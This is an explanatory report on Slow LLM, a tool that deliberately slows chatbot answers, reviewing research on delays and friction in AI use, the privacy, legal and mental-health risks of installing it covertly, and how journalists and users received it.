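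OpenAI has tried a gentler way to limit long sessions: ChatGPT now shows reminders to take a break, which people can understand and dismiss. OpenAI doesn't report whether the reminders help people with delusions, and there seems to be no published trial of breaks, usage limits or slower answers for this purpose. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested two chatbots through the same interface customers use, stopped each conversation after 20 turns and didn't study effects over several sessions.

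The closest thing to evidence is the British patient's treatment. The hospital wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. But he was also taking an antipsychotic and a sleeping pill, seeing a psychologist, and had stopped using drugs, so nobody can tell whether losing the chatbot contributed. The hospital also stopped his access altogether, a much stronger measure than a delay.

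### Advice to families, and the risk of a hidden fault

Clinicians mostly recommend talking. Sheffield suggests acknowledging what the person is experiencing, so that they can begin to rely on family and clinicians instead of a chatbot to make sense of it. It is possible to acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing that the government is following them. Sheffield's advice is for psychiatrists, and she also urges them to ask patients regularly how they use AI and whether it is isolating them, but relatives could ask the same questions.

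Sarma wants patients to tell their doctors what they discuss with chatbots, even if they fear being judged. Spencer Roux, a patient adviser who worked with Torous, stresses that psychosis is treatable and that the people around a patient should try to understand its underlying causes and provide structured support. Østergaard urges people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious about using chatbots at all. Someone who has stopped sleeping, or who talks about harming themselves or others, needs urgent medical help first.

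Secretly slowing the chatbot would fit badly with this advice, and it might make the illness worse. People with persecutory delusions often find meaning in the behaviour of machines. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that their phones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts or choosing content to harass them. A chatbot that suddenly slows down on one laptop but not on another could look like proof that somebody is interfering, and a relative who had secretly installed Slow LLM would in fact be interfering.

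People who believe that a chatbot is conscious might think it is dying or under attack, rather than faulty, when it slows to a few words at a time. Moore, Anthis and colleagues found that users often feared the erasure of "their" chatbot, and that this fear appeared to fuel delusions about the companies that make chatbots. Buck and Maheux recount a press report of a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who came to believe that OpenAI's executives had killed an AI entity called Juliet, and threatened to kill the executives.

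The danger from a hidden slowdown is an inference from these cases that nobody appears to have tested. A person who knows about a restriction has less to make sense of. The British patient's family and doctors restricted his access openly, and when he was home and thinking more clearly, he agreed to keep the restriction.

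## Does making people wait change how they use a tool?

Waiting can change how people use a tool, but a lot depends on when the wait comes. People who have to pause before opening a social media app open it much less. But in the closest test of a slow chatbot, people who waited 20 seconds for each answer sent about as many messages as people who waited two seconds. No published study appears to have tested Slow LLM itself.

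### Four kinds of friction and three effects

Designers can put friction between people and a tool in at least four ways:

- A pause before access: the user has to wait before the tool opens.
- A slow answer: the user can ask straight away, but the reply takes longer. Slow LLM does this.
- A task to do first: the user has to make an attempt of their own before the tool helps.
- A cap on use: the tool stops helping after a set time or number of requests.

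A slow answer comes after people have typed and sent a question, whereas a pause before access comes while they are still deciding whether to use the tool. Giving up on a slow answer wastes the effort of writing the question, while continuing only requires waiting.

Friction can make people use a tool less, think more while using it, or learn more, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, a student who finds ChatGPT too slow and copies a friend's essay instead has used it less but learned nothing. Another student might use it as often as before but check its answers more carefully. Lavigne says he wants people to think about how they use chatbots, but slowing chatbots down would address his worry about lost skills only if people also learned more.

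### Slow answers

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like Slow LLM, reported in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They had 240 Americans who regularly used AI assistants do three short tasks with GPT-4o. Some had to produce something, such as a slogan, and others had to give advice, for instance to a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. After that, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

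The length of the wait didn't measurably change how many messages people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text. The task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 messages when producing something and 5.1 when giving advice. People who waited longer didn't report more frustration or effort either. Almost one in five people in the 20-second group said they hadn't noticed any delay.

Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45 per cent said it made little or no difference. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, said they had changed how they wrote their messages, for example by putting more into each one. Only five said they used the wait productively, to plan the next question or reread the instructions. That is discouraging if Slow LLM is supposed to give people time to think, although the researchers didn't directly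 ask what people did while they waited.

But these waits were short compared with Slow LLM's. The earlier example of a 300-token answer took 195 seconds longer with two-second pauses than without the extension. For someone who sends 6.2 messages, the extra waiting comes to:

- 20-second group compared with 2-second group: 6.2 × 18 seconds = about 2 minutes
- Slow LLM with two-second pauses: 6.2 × 195 seconds = about 20 minutes

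The session typically took 25 minutes, so people may have tolerated two extra minutes when they wouldn't have tolerated 20. They were also paid a flat $4 and had no deadline. The delay came before the first word, whereas Slow LLM slows the text as it appears. The experiment is good evidence that a modest delay doesn't put people off, but it can't show how they would respond to an extreme one.

#### Thinking during the wait

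Older evidence suggests that slowness can improve people's judgement. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, were interested in algorithms that advise on serious decisions, such as whether to consider a prisoner for parole, but they ran their experiments on simple visual recognition tasks. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on these experiments, reports that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the responses were slower. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own reasoning with the algorithm's.

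This is the best support for the idea that people think while they wait. But a person looking at a picture can make their own estimate in a few seconds and then compare it with the algorithm's. Someone who has asked a chatbot for an essay has nothing to compare with the answer unless they start writing the essay themselves.

Later experiments suggest that a delay alone isn't enough to improve people's decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who distrusted an AI saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before its recommendation appeared, but their decisions didn't improve. When people trusted the AI a lot, forcing them to pause and consider its advice made them less likely to accept it when it was wrong.

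Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it only some of the time reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. They relied on the AI less, but were no better at telling when it was right.

A delay can even make people think less. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment with interactive charts in which adding half a second to every action led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations. When each question takes longer, people may skip follow-ups that would have exposed a mistake, as well as idle ones.

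What happens during a delay may matter more than its length. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) studied dialogue systems that slow a conversation to encourage reflection, for instance by asking for clarification, and reported that the conversations were longer but more successful. Slow LLM, by contrast, only delivers the same answer later.

### A pause before access

The best evidence that waiting makes people use something less comes from phones. People install an app called one sec that interrupts them when they open other apps, usually social media. It shows a message encouraging them to think again, makes them wait briefly and lets them cancel. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning and colleagues, 2023) used data collected from 280 users over six weeks. TIME reported that use of the apps fell by 57 per cent, partly because people backed out when interrupted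 and partly because they tried to open the apps less often.

This is a large effect for such a small obstacle. But the 57 per cent reflects the message, the wait and the offer to cancel together, so it can't all be attributed to the wait. Everyone in the study had also chosen to install an app to help them cut down, and one of the researchers, Frederik Riedel, had made the app.

People often open Instagram by reflex, and a moment's pause is enough for some of them to realise they didn't want anything from it. But people usually open a chatbot because they have a question or a task, which will still be there after the pause. A version of one sec for ChatGPT might therefore reduce idle conversation but do little to stop people using it for homework.

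The evidence on learning is less encouraging. In their tutoring experiment, Fischer and colleagues gave students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. Of the students who had an AI tutor, one group could use it throughout, while another had to read alone for the first ten minutes. The researchers expected reading alone first to help.

Instead, students with free access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students without a tutor, while students who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was borderline. If the wait made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about one time in 15 (p = 0.066). So there is no sign that the wait helped, though it may not have done any harm.

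Their message records suggest why. Students with free access read for nearly six minutes before asking anything, then used the tutor more as they went along. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened, at about twice the rate per minute. Fischer and colleagues think these students had accumulated questions they could have cleared up while reading. They couldn't take notes, which probably made this worse.

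Students thought it best to read for about 16 minutes before turning to a tutor, longer than the researchers had made anyone wait. Many people share Lavigne's intuition that struggling alone first is good for learning, but following it didn't help in this experiment.

### Trying first

A delay is more likely to improve people's thinking if they have to do something during it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", their term for designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. One design made people wait for the advice. According to Communications of the ACM, the team recruited about 200 people through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks.

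Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. This result covers several designs, so it doesn't show that waiting alone would work. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't. If the same is true of Slow LLM, it would most help people who were already inclined to think for themselves.

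Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied when people should get help from a chatbot. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council that had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them unreliable, and write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout, and some not at all.

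The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for mistakes. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
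| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given only ten minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they worked alone first. The reversal is statistically solid, although any one of the differences between the 30-minute essay scores could be due to chance. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered fewer of the documents than people who never had it.

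The people who had plenty of time and got the chatbot late wrote essays that scored the same as those written without one, but their arguments were less one-sided. Some had argued only against the offer, then added a few points in its favour after the chatbot listed them. This benefit came from using a chatbot after forming an opinion.

Slow LLM might have a similar effect if people started writing while they waited. But the wait also uses up their time, and someone with an essay due in ten minutes is in the table's worst case, where help arrives too late to be useful.

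The two experiments with delayed help may seem to conflict because their chatbots were used for different tasks. The tutor in Fischer and colleagues' experiment explained a text that students had to understand for a test. The chatbot in Zhi and colleagues' experiment could supply the arguments that people were supposed to find themselves. A delay gives people a chance to think of an argument, but it may leave a student who needs an explanation confused.

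#### Six awkward chatbots

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six inconvenient chatbots and had 24 people write a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each. Each participant also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one without any chatbot. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that each paragraph was their own.

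| How the chatbot worked | Ownership | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Blurred the answer unless the user held down four keys | 3.0 | No increase |
| Required a tentative answer from the user first | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Hid the answer again after 15 seconds | 3.2 | No increase |
| Gave one sentence at a time | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Required at least 20 words and replied with about half as many as the user wrote | 3.9 | 3.4 |
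| Replied only with questions | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| No chatbot | 4.7 | None |

Making a chatbot harder to use didn't make people use it less, at least when they had to use it for the experiment. With four of the six designs, they sent more messages because each reply gave them less. With the other two, which restricted access to the answer, some people asked for shorter answers that they could take in before the text disappeared. One said of the timed version, "I just wrote it myself," which is what Lavigne hopes for, but others became preoccupied with getting the text back.

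People could later recall 38 per cent of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot and 88 per cent of what they had written alone. The chatbot that asked only questions raised recall to about 78 per cent. Of the six designs, only the one that required people to give a tentative answer first didn't clearly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this was because the chatbot still gave people finished prose to adopt after they had contributed an idea. Slow LLM also gives people finished prose, after a delay.

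The sample was small and the recall test came in the same session, so the study offers little evidence about lasting skills. But people took longer, on average, with every one of the inconvenient chatbots than with no chatbot, which weakens the case for all such designs. Someone who wants to practise writing a short paragraph would do better to write it without a chatbot.

Chen and Gero also tried hiding an answer until a waiting period ended, but dropped the idea before the experiment. They thought a long delay might suit an app that people want to quit, but in a chat it "risked feeling punitive". They wanted chatbot users to stay involved in their own work. Lavigne is happy for users to give up on the chatbot, so a punitive delay may suit him better.

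### Limits on help

No published experiment appears to have capped how many questions people can ask a chatbot and then tested what they learned. The nearest evidence comes from a 12-week online chess training programme that Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani (who led the Turkish mathematics experiment) and Osbert Bastani ran for 216 chess club members. All the participants had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

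The students played against a chess program adjusted to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone received an alert when there was an especially good move to find, and feedback after they moved. Half the students also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted, while the other half could not request it.

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, by Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that students with a button for AI help improved by 30 per cent, while students without it improved by 64 per cent. Those with the button played better during training but worse in tests without it. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference in skill remained weeks after the training ended.

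Most experiments on AI and learning last an hour or less, so this experiment is unusually strong evidence that restricting help can improve a skill. The button gives students the solution, much as a chatbot does when someone asks it for a finished essay. But students with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using it made training feel less rewarding. Some of the gap may come from practising less.

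The students overused the button even though they knew it was bad for them. Skilled players overused it too, but having it hurt the most motivated students less. A warning alone would probably not have stopped the students, which supports Lavigne's decision to build an obstacle.

The harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. A good restriction would therefore depend on what the person could do alone, but Slow LLM delays answers about train timetables and answers to essay questions in the same way.

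Knowledge at Wharton recommends making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many hints they can request. Both ideas are sensible, but the chess experiment didn't test either of them. A student who waits 30 seconds still sees the best move.

### Which friction does what

The evidence for the four kinds of friction is uneven, and for slow answers there is nothing on learning at all.

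| Friction | Do people use the tool less? | Do they think more? | Do they learn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before access | Yes, for social media | Little evidence | Not in the one trial with an AI tutor |
| Slow answer | Not with waits of up to 20 seconds | Sometimes, in simple visual tasks | Apparently untested |
| Task to do first | Not consistently | Yes, though they need enough time | Better short-term recall with some designs |
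| Cap on use | Yes, by definition | Little evidence | Yes, at chess |

If the aim is to protect skills, there is a much stronger case for restricting ready-made solutions than for delivering them slowly. Slow LLM could still work if the delay is long enough that people stop asking for solutions, which would make it an informal cap. Whether they stop depends on what else is available.

### Switching, uninstalling and getting used to it

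People who find a tool slow can switch to another one. Tan and colleagues cite research on web search in which people preferred to click on the page that loaded faster, even when the content was identical. People can easily switch between chatbots too. Most of the experiments weren't able to measure switching because the researchers gave people one tool and told them to use it. Fischer and colleagues also blocked every other website.

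The same problem could affect one sec, because someone who backs out of Instagram on a phone can open it on a laptop, and the phone won't record that. But people who install an obstacle for themselves don't want to get around it, at least when they install it. For them, having to open a different chatbot is another small obstacle and gives them another chance to reconsider. This doesn't apply to someone who never agreed to the delay.

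Some people also satisfy a rule while avoiding its purpose. When Chen and Gero required longer messages, one participant padded requests with repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Slow LLM is harder to get around this way because it doesn't require users to do anything. But a user can request a shorter answer, as some of Chen and Gero's participants did, or ask for everything in one message and do something else while waiting.

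Uninstalling the extension is easier still. The low ratings for the most effective forms of cognitive forcing suggest that people may first remove the obstacles they most need. But people will sometimes accept friction if they can see its purpose. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025. It takes students through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer, and users can turn it on when they want to learn and off when they don't. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted the same kind of choice.

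People tried to open their apps less often over the six weeks, which suggests that they hadn't simply got used to one sec. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) studied everyday use of one sec over a longer period, and Chen and Gero cite their work as evidence that such delays support more deliberate use.

This may not carry over to slow answers. Each time one sec appears, people can choose to cancel with one tap. Slow LLM doesn't suggest an alternative, so people could learn to check their email while the text loads and use the chatbot as much as before.

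### Whether a slow answer looks more thoughtful

Slowing a chatbot could also backfire by making its answers seem more impressive. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people rated answers from the same model as more thoughtful after waiting 9 seconds (an average of 6.09 out of 7) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. About 31 per cent of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

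The differences are small, and the wait had no measurable effect on how much people said they trusted the information. By contrast, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly, but did not lose trust in slow human predictions. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that people found animated characters less competent when they replied slowly, and were less willing to talk to them again.

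People's expectations probably explain much of the disagreement. They see a delay as a sign of effort when the task seems hard, but as a fault when it seems easy. AI companies have taught their customers to associate slowness with quality by selling "reasoning" models that take longer and often do better. Tan and colleagues left out labels such as "Analyzing your request...", which have increased trust in other research. An ordinary chatbot that displays such labels might therefore benefit more from a delay than theirs did.

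Slow LLM probably carries less of this risk than a silent pause would. When text arrives a few words at a time, the model seems to have already begun its answer, so a long delay looks more like a bad connection than careful thought. Some people in the 20-second group started to wonder whether their internet had cut out.

The risk is greater for people who don't know that someone has slowed their network. They might trust a wrong answer more because it took three minutes to appear.

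## Is it safe and fair to install it on someone else's computer or network?

The browser extension poses a modest risk to someone who installs it on their own computer. The network version is riskier because whoever runs the server can see nearly every website the household looks up. Secretly installing either version on another adult's computer is hard to justify and may be a crime in the US and the UK. *SLOW LLM* nevertheless invites visitors to install it on "the computer of a loved one".

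### What each version exposes

The table shows who could learn what, assuming that the proxy passes traffic on without decrypting it.

| Information | Browser extension | Network version, Lavigne's server | Network version, self-run server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversations | The extension's code | Nobody on the way | Nobody on the way |
| When and how much someone chats | The extension's code | Lavigne | Whoever runs the server |
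| Names of other websites visited | Nobody | Lavigne | Whoever runs the server |

Slow LLM has access to the ChatGPT and Claude websites. Mozilla's *About permission request messages for Firefox extensions* explains that an extension with access to a website could read its pages and anything the user types there, including passwords. Chatbot pages also display old conversations, so the extension may be able to read years of questions about health or a marriage.

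Lavigne's declaration that he collects no data is somewhat reassuring, because secretly copying conversations would break Mozilla's rules. According to Mozilla's *Extension data collection*, developers must tell users about any personal data that an extension collects or transmits, including chat messages. But browsers normally update extensions automatically, so a later version could behave differently from any version that someone has checked. Someone who installs Slow LLM on a partner's laptop accepts these risks on the partner's behalf.

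The network version exposes less of each conversation but more of the rest of a person's life. The DNS server receives the name of almost every site that devices on the network look up, including sites unrelated to chatbots. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, gives the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, whose website is public even though the fact that a particular person visits it should be private. Encrypting the queries hides them from eavesdroppers but not from the server that answers them.

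Lavigne would usually see a household's lookups mixed together, because they come from one router, but habits are still distinctive. Wicinski cites a study that used lookups alone to recognise users from one day to the next, with 73.1 per cent accuracy.

Whoever runs a DNS server can also send people to the wrong address, which Slow LLM has to do for the chatbots. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) describes how Russian military intelligence used the same method by changing the DNS settings on home and small-office routers. Laptops and phones picked up the new settings automatically. The Russian servers then gave false addresses for services such as Outlook's webmail, and the spies could read the encrypted traffic of anyone who clicked past a certificate warning.

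Lavigne has no such purpose, but anyone who broke into his server would gain the same power over the networks that use it. The server might also go offline, and a network with no backup DNS server would then lose access to most of the web until someone changed the router's settings back.

Lavigne's warning to 404 Media against using a random person's DNS server is therefore sound, as is his advice to run one's own. But many DNS programs can keep a log, so whoever runs a household's server could see what the others look up. A husband could learn that his wife has been looking up divorce lawyers, and she might well prefer that a stranger knew instead of him.

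### Whether encryption hides the conversation

If setting up Slow LLM involves changing only the router, the conversation itself should stay encrypted. The proxy could read it unnoticed only if someone also installed, on each device, a certificate that Lavigne controls. Being asked to install one, or seeing a certificate warning on claude.ai after changing the router, is good reason to stop and change the setting back.

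Encryption doesn't hide how much data passes through a network or when. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that this can reveal the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 language models questions about whether money laundering is legal, in 100 wordings, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering questions from the size and timing of the encrypted replies.

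The researchers estimated that for 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could find up to a fifth of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added defences by November 2025. McDonald and Bar Or don't list Anthropic or Google among them. One defence disguises the length of each piece of a reply by adding random text to it. On Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, this defence lowered the software's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, where 100 would be perfect. McDonald and Bar Or still think the remaining risk is probably not a practical one with current techniques.

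The leak still exists. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) correctly identified the kind of request a person had made, out of six possibilities, 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. They tested small models that anyone can download, and only 60 different prompts, so their software might do worse with the variety of things people ask ChatGPT.

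Lavigne's proxy is positioned to allow this kind of eavesdropping, but it would take deliberate work, and nothing suggests that he does it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI agents on staff computers, says that this analysis requires software trained for each provider and gives only a probable answer, without identifying the user. It also warns that guessing topics comes "uncomfortably close" to content that a workplace tool shouldn't examine. An employer who ran the proxy might be more tempted to eavesdrop than Lavigne is.

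### Four people who might find their chatbot slow

People who install Slow LLM on their own computer know why the chatbot is slow and can turn the extension off when something is urgent. Someone who likes the idea but doesn't want to use a stranger's server could also try *SlowDNS, a deliberately slow DNS proxy*, a free program that people run themselves. It delays the address lookup for chosen websites by 30 seconds, which its programmer recommends to "retrain learned browsing habits". This kind of pause before a site opens has worked for social media.

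Parents don't need a child's agreement for every rule about screens, and slowing ChatGPT for a nine-year-old isn't unusual. Secretly slowing it for a 16-year-old is different, because a teenager is likely to notice that the chatbot works normally on mobile data and may then wonder what else their parents have changed. A teenager who knows about the rule can argue with it, or mention that a teacher has told the class to use a chatbot.

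When an employer or school announces that it is slowing chatbots, people know about it but haven't necessarily consented, because few can take their work or education elsewhere. Without an announcement, most would never find out because, as Wicinski notes, devices don't normally tell users when a network changes its DNS server. A fair announcement would explain what is being slowed and why, who can see their DNS lookups, and how to get an exemption.

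Exemptions matter most for people who use chatbots because of a disability. A blind student might ask ChatGPT to describe a diagram, and an employee with dyslexia might have it check every email. The delay takes away help that their classmates or colleagues don't need. The network version slows everyone by default, so the school or employer would have to exempt these users by putting their devices on a different DNS server.

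A partner or colleague who isn't told about Slow LLM can't ask for an exemption, and the person who installed it can't be sure what the other person uses the chatbot for.

### The argument for secrecy

The best reason for not telling people that Slow LLM is installed is that they could remove it. The reviewer at Tom's Guide had done so by the time the review appeared. People who rely on chatbots most may be the least willing to accept a delay, even if they would benefit from it. A defender of secrecy could add that a slow website is a minor nuisance, and that AI companies often change their chatbots without asking users.

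How minor it is depends on how much someone uses the chatbot. With two-second pauses, the 300-token answer from earlier took 195 seconds longer than usual. A colleague who needed 20 such answers in a day would wait an extra 65 minutes:

20 × 195 seconds = 3,900 seconds = 65 minutes

Someone whose chatbot is secretly slowed down might miss a deadline and get the blame, or waste time looking for the fault. When Claude seemed to get worse in the spring of 2026, users spent weeks comparing anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Those users were complaining about quality rather than speed, but they could compare their experiences. The victim of a secret installation would find that everyone else's chatbot was working normally, and might pay for a new laptop or a more expensive subscription that didn't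 help. For someone with persecutory delusions, the hidden interference could do more serious harm.

Secrecy may also be less necessary than it seems. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge", use it for a design that steers people but leaves them an easy way to choose something else. A hidden delay hardly counts as a nudge, because people can't easily refuse something they don't know about.

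Experiments suggest that nudges can work even when people know about them. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) gave people a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care with one option already selected, and the preselection still influenced those who had been told about it. But accepting a preselected option takes no effort, whereas a slow chatbot is annoying, so telling people about Slow LLM may weaken its effect more. The app one sec is a closer comparison. Its users knew why they were waiting and still opened social media much less often, though they had all chosen to install it.

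Telling people the extension is installed also serves Lavigne's purpose. He wants them to think about how they use chatbots, and they have no reason to do that if they think OpenAI's service is slow that day.

### Experiments on "unwitting subjects"

Lavigne may have been mostly joking when he talked about trying Slow LLM on unwitting subjects, since 404 Media's reporter described his tone as mischievous. But he also thought it would be interesting to see how people reacted.

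The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and there is no workable alternative. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. A prank on a colleague would not meet this standard if the colleague never learned why Claude had been slow.

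Lavigne could get much the same surprise with volunteers. He could tell them that their chatbot might behave differently at some point in the next month, let them leave at any time, and explain everything at the end. They wouldn't know when the change would come or that it would be a delay. Some might guess, which would make the results less natural, but he could also interview them afterwards about what they had thought was wrong.

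US federal regulations on human research cover systematic investigations meant to produce generalisable knowledge. They may not apply to an artist who slows a few friends' chatbots for an art project, even though the friends would lose just as much time as they would in a study.

### What the law covers

In both the US and the UK, legality depends heavily on whether the person had permission. The main American statute, in the text published by GovInfo, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, code or command and so intentionally cause unauthorised damage to a "protected computer", which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet. A separate offence covers deliberately accessing such a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.

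The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, counts impairing the "availability" of data, a program or a system as "damage", even if the machine still works. A prosecutor could argue that Slow LLM does this, though a defence lawyer could reply that the whole answer still arrives.

The British wording fits Slow LLM more closely. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits an act that a person knows is unauthorised if they intend it to impair a computer's operation or to "prevent or hinder access to any program or data". Recklessness can be enough, and the hindrance can be temporary. Section 1 also makes it an offence to use a computer to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Someone who gets into a partner's laptop without permission could therefore commit an offence before installing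 anything.

People can generally authorise changes to a computer or router that they own and control, and an employer can authorise its IT department to make them. An employee who changes the office router as a joke probably doesn't have permission. Knowing a partner's password doesn't give someone permission to alter their computer. A router that two adults share is a harder case, since each might be entitled to change its settings but not to interfere with the other's laptop.

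Permission to change the router doesn't determine whether an employer or school may keep the records. In 2021, Wicinski knew of no country with a privacy law specifically for DNS data, and no court precedent on how general privacy law applies to it. Employment and disability law may impose further duties, which vary by place.

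## Did people use it, and what did they make of it?

Slow LLM got plenty of attention, but few people seem to have kept using it. Mozilla counted three Firefox users on 1 August 2026, and no school or office appears to have reported running the network version. Journalists mostly liked the idea. A Tom's Guide reviewer tried the extension, found that it made her think about her habits, and then removed it.

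### Three users on Firefox

Mozilla's page for the extension, *SLOW LLM*, showed three users and no reviews on 1 August, nearly five months after its release. The German-language version had no reviews in April. Lavigne had not updated the extension since 13 March, so any later change to ChatGPT's or Claude's website could have stopped it from slowing answers for those three users.

Mozilla's counts estimate how many browsers have an add-on at the time, so they leave out anyone who tried Slow LLM for an afternoon. They also leave out Chrome, which is where most users would be. Chrome accounts for close to 70 per cent of web traffic and Firefox for perhaps 2.5 per cent. If Slow LLM's users were divided between the two browsers in the same proportion, the Chrome figure would be:

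3 × (70 ÷ 2.5) = 84 users

This is a very rough guess, since one more Firefox user would raise it by 28. It is probably too low, because the press stories in March covered the Chrome version and didn't mention Firefox. The real number could be several hundred or a few thousand. But even 10,000 users would be only one for every 120,000 weekly ChatGPT users.

Lavigne gives no user numbers for either version on the project's website, SLOW LLM. Users of the network version are harder to count than those of the browser extension. He could count the routers that contact his DNS server, but one router might serve a couple or a whole school, and he wouldn't see anyone who followed his advice and ran their own server.

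Lavigne told 404 Media in March that he hadn't heard from anyone who had successfully deployed Slow LLM on a work or school network. That was to be expected, since most people first learned of it from that interview. Open deployments are probably very rare, because a school that slowed chatbots openly would have to tell hundreds of students, and one of them would surely have complained online. Others could have deployed it secretly since then without anybody hearing of it, as they would have good reason to keep quiet.

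### What journalists made of it

The 404 Media reporter sided with Lavigne, calling it "uniquely terrifying" in the article's first sentence to watch people hand their thinking to chatbots. The reporter presents Slow LLM as a way to discourage friends, family and even strangers from using chatbots, and as the latest of Lavigne's "impish tech provocations".

It also mentions a much more serious project from 2018, when Lavigne used public LinkedIn profiles to build a large database of agents who worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The database later disappeared from GitHub and Medium, a publishing site. Slow LLM doesn't seem to have alarmed anyone in the same way, and Mozilla was still offering it in August.

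The story soon reached people who weren't looking for criticism of AI, when Reid retold it for Supercar Blondie, a motoring brand with a technology site. Lavigne had made a mock commercial for Slow LLM, and Reid's article is close to a real one. It suggests that the extension may be the answer for readers who worry about their use of AI, and mentions research in which AI gave workers "brain fry" or made them work more than ever. A slower chatbot seems an odd remedy for those complaints, since waiting three minutes for each answer would not reduce anyone's workload.

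Still, this may have been more useful to Lavigne than a sympathetic article in a publication whose readers already had doubts. Someone who came for the cars and started wondering how often they ask ChatGPT for help is closer to the audience he needs. Reid had also seen the extension working and thought Lavigne might be right that people would give up on chatbots in a rage.

### The trial at Tom's Guide

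Amanda Caswell, who describes herself as an AI power user, tried Slow LLM for Tom's Guide. She found the delay so frustrating that she went back to Google for her search. She also wrote that the tool made her question whether people are getting too comfortable using AI for everything. She had removed the extension by the time she published her review.

Lavigne could reasonably count this as a success, since he wanted people to think a little more about their use of chatbots. But Caswell knew what the extension was for and, as a reviewer, had to find something to say about it, so she might have had the same thoughts after reading its website.

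Caswell's switch to Google also doesn't show that people will go back to doing the work themselves when a chatbot is slow. She was searching for something, so a search engine was the obvious substitute. Google can't write a cover letter in the same way, so a person who wanted one would have had to write it, wait for it, or open another chatbot. Her experience does show that someone will abandon a slow chatbot when a fast alternative is easily available.

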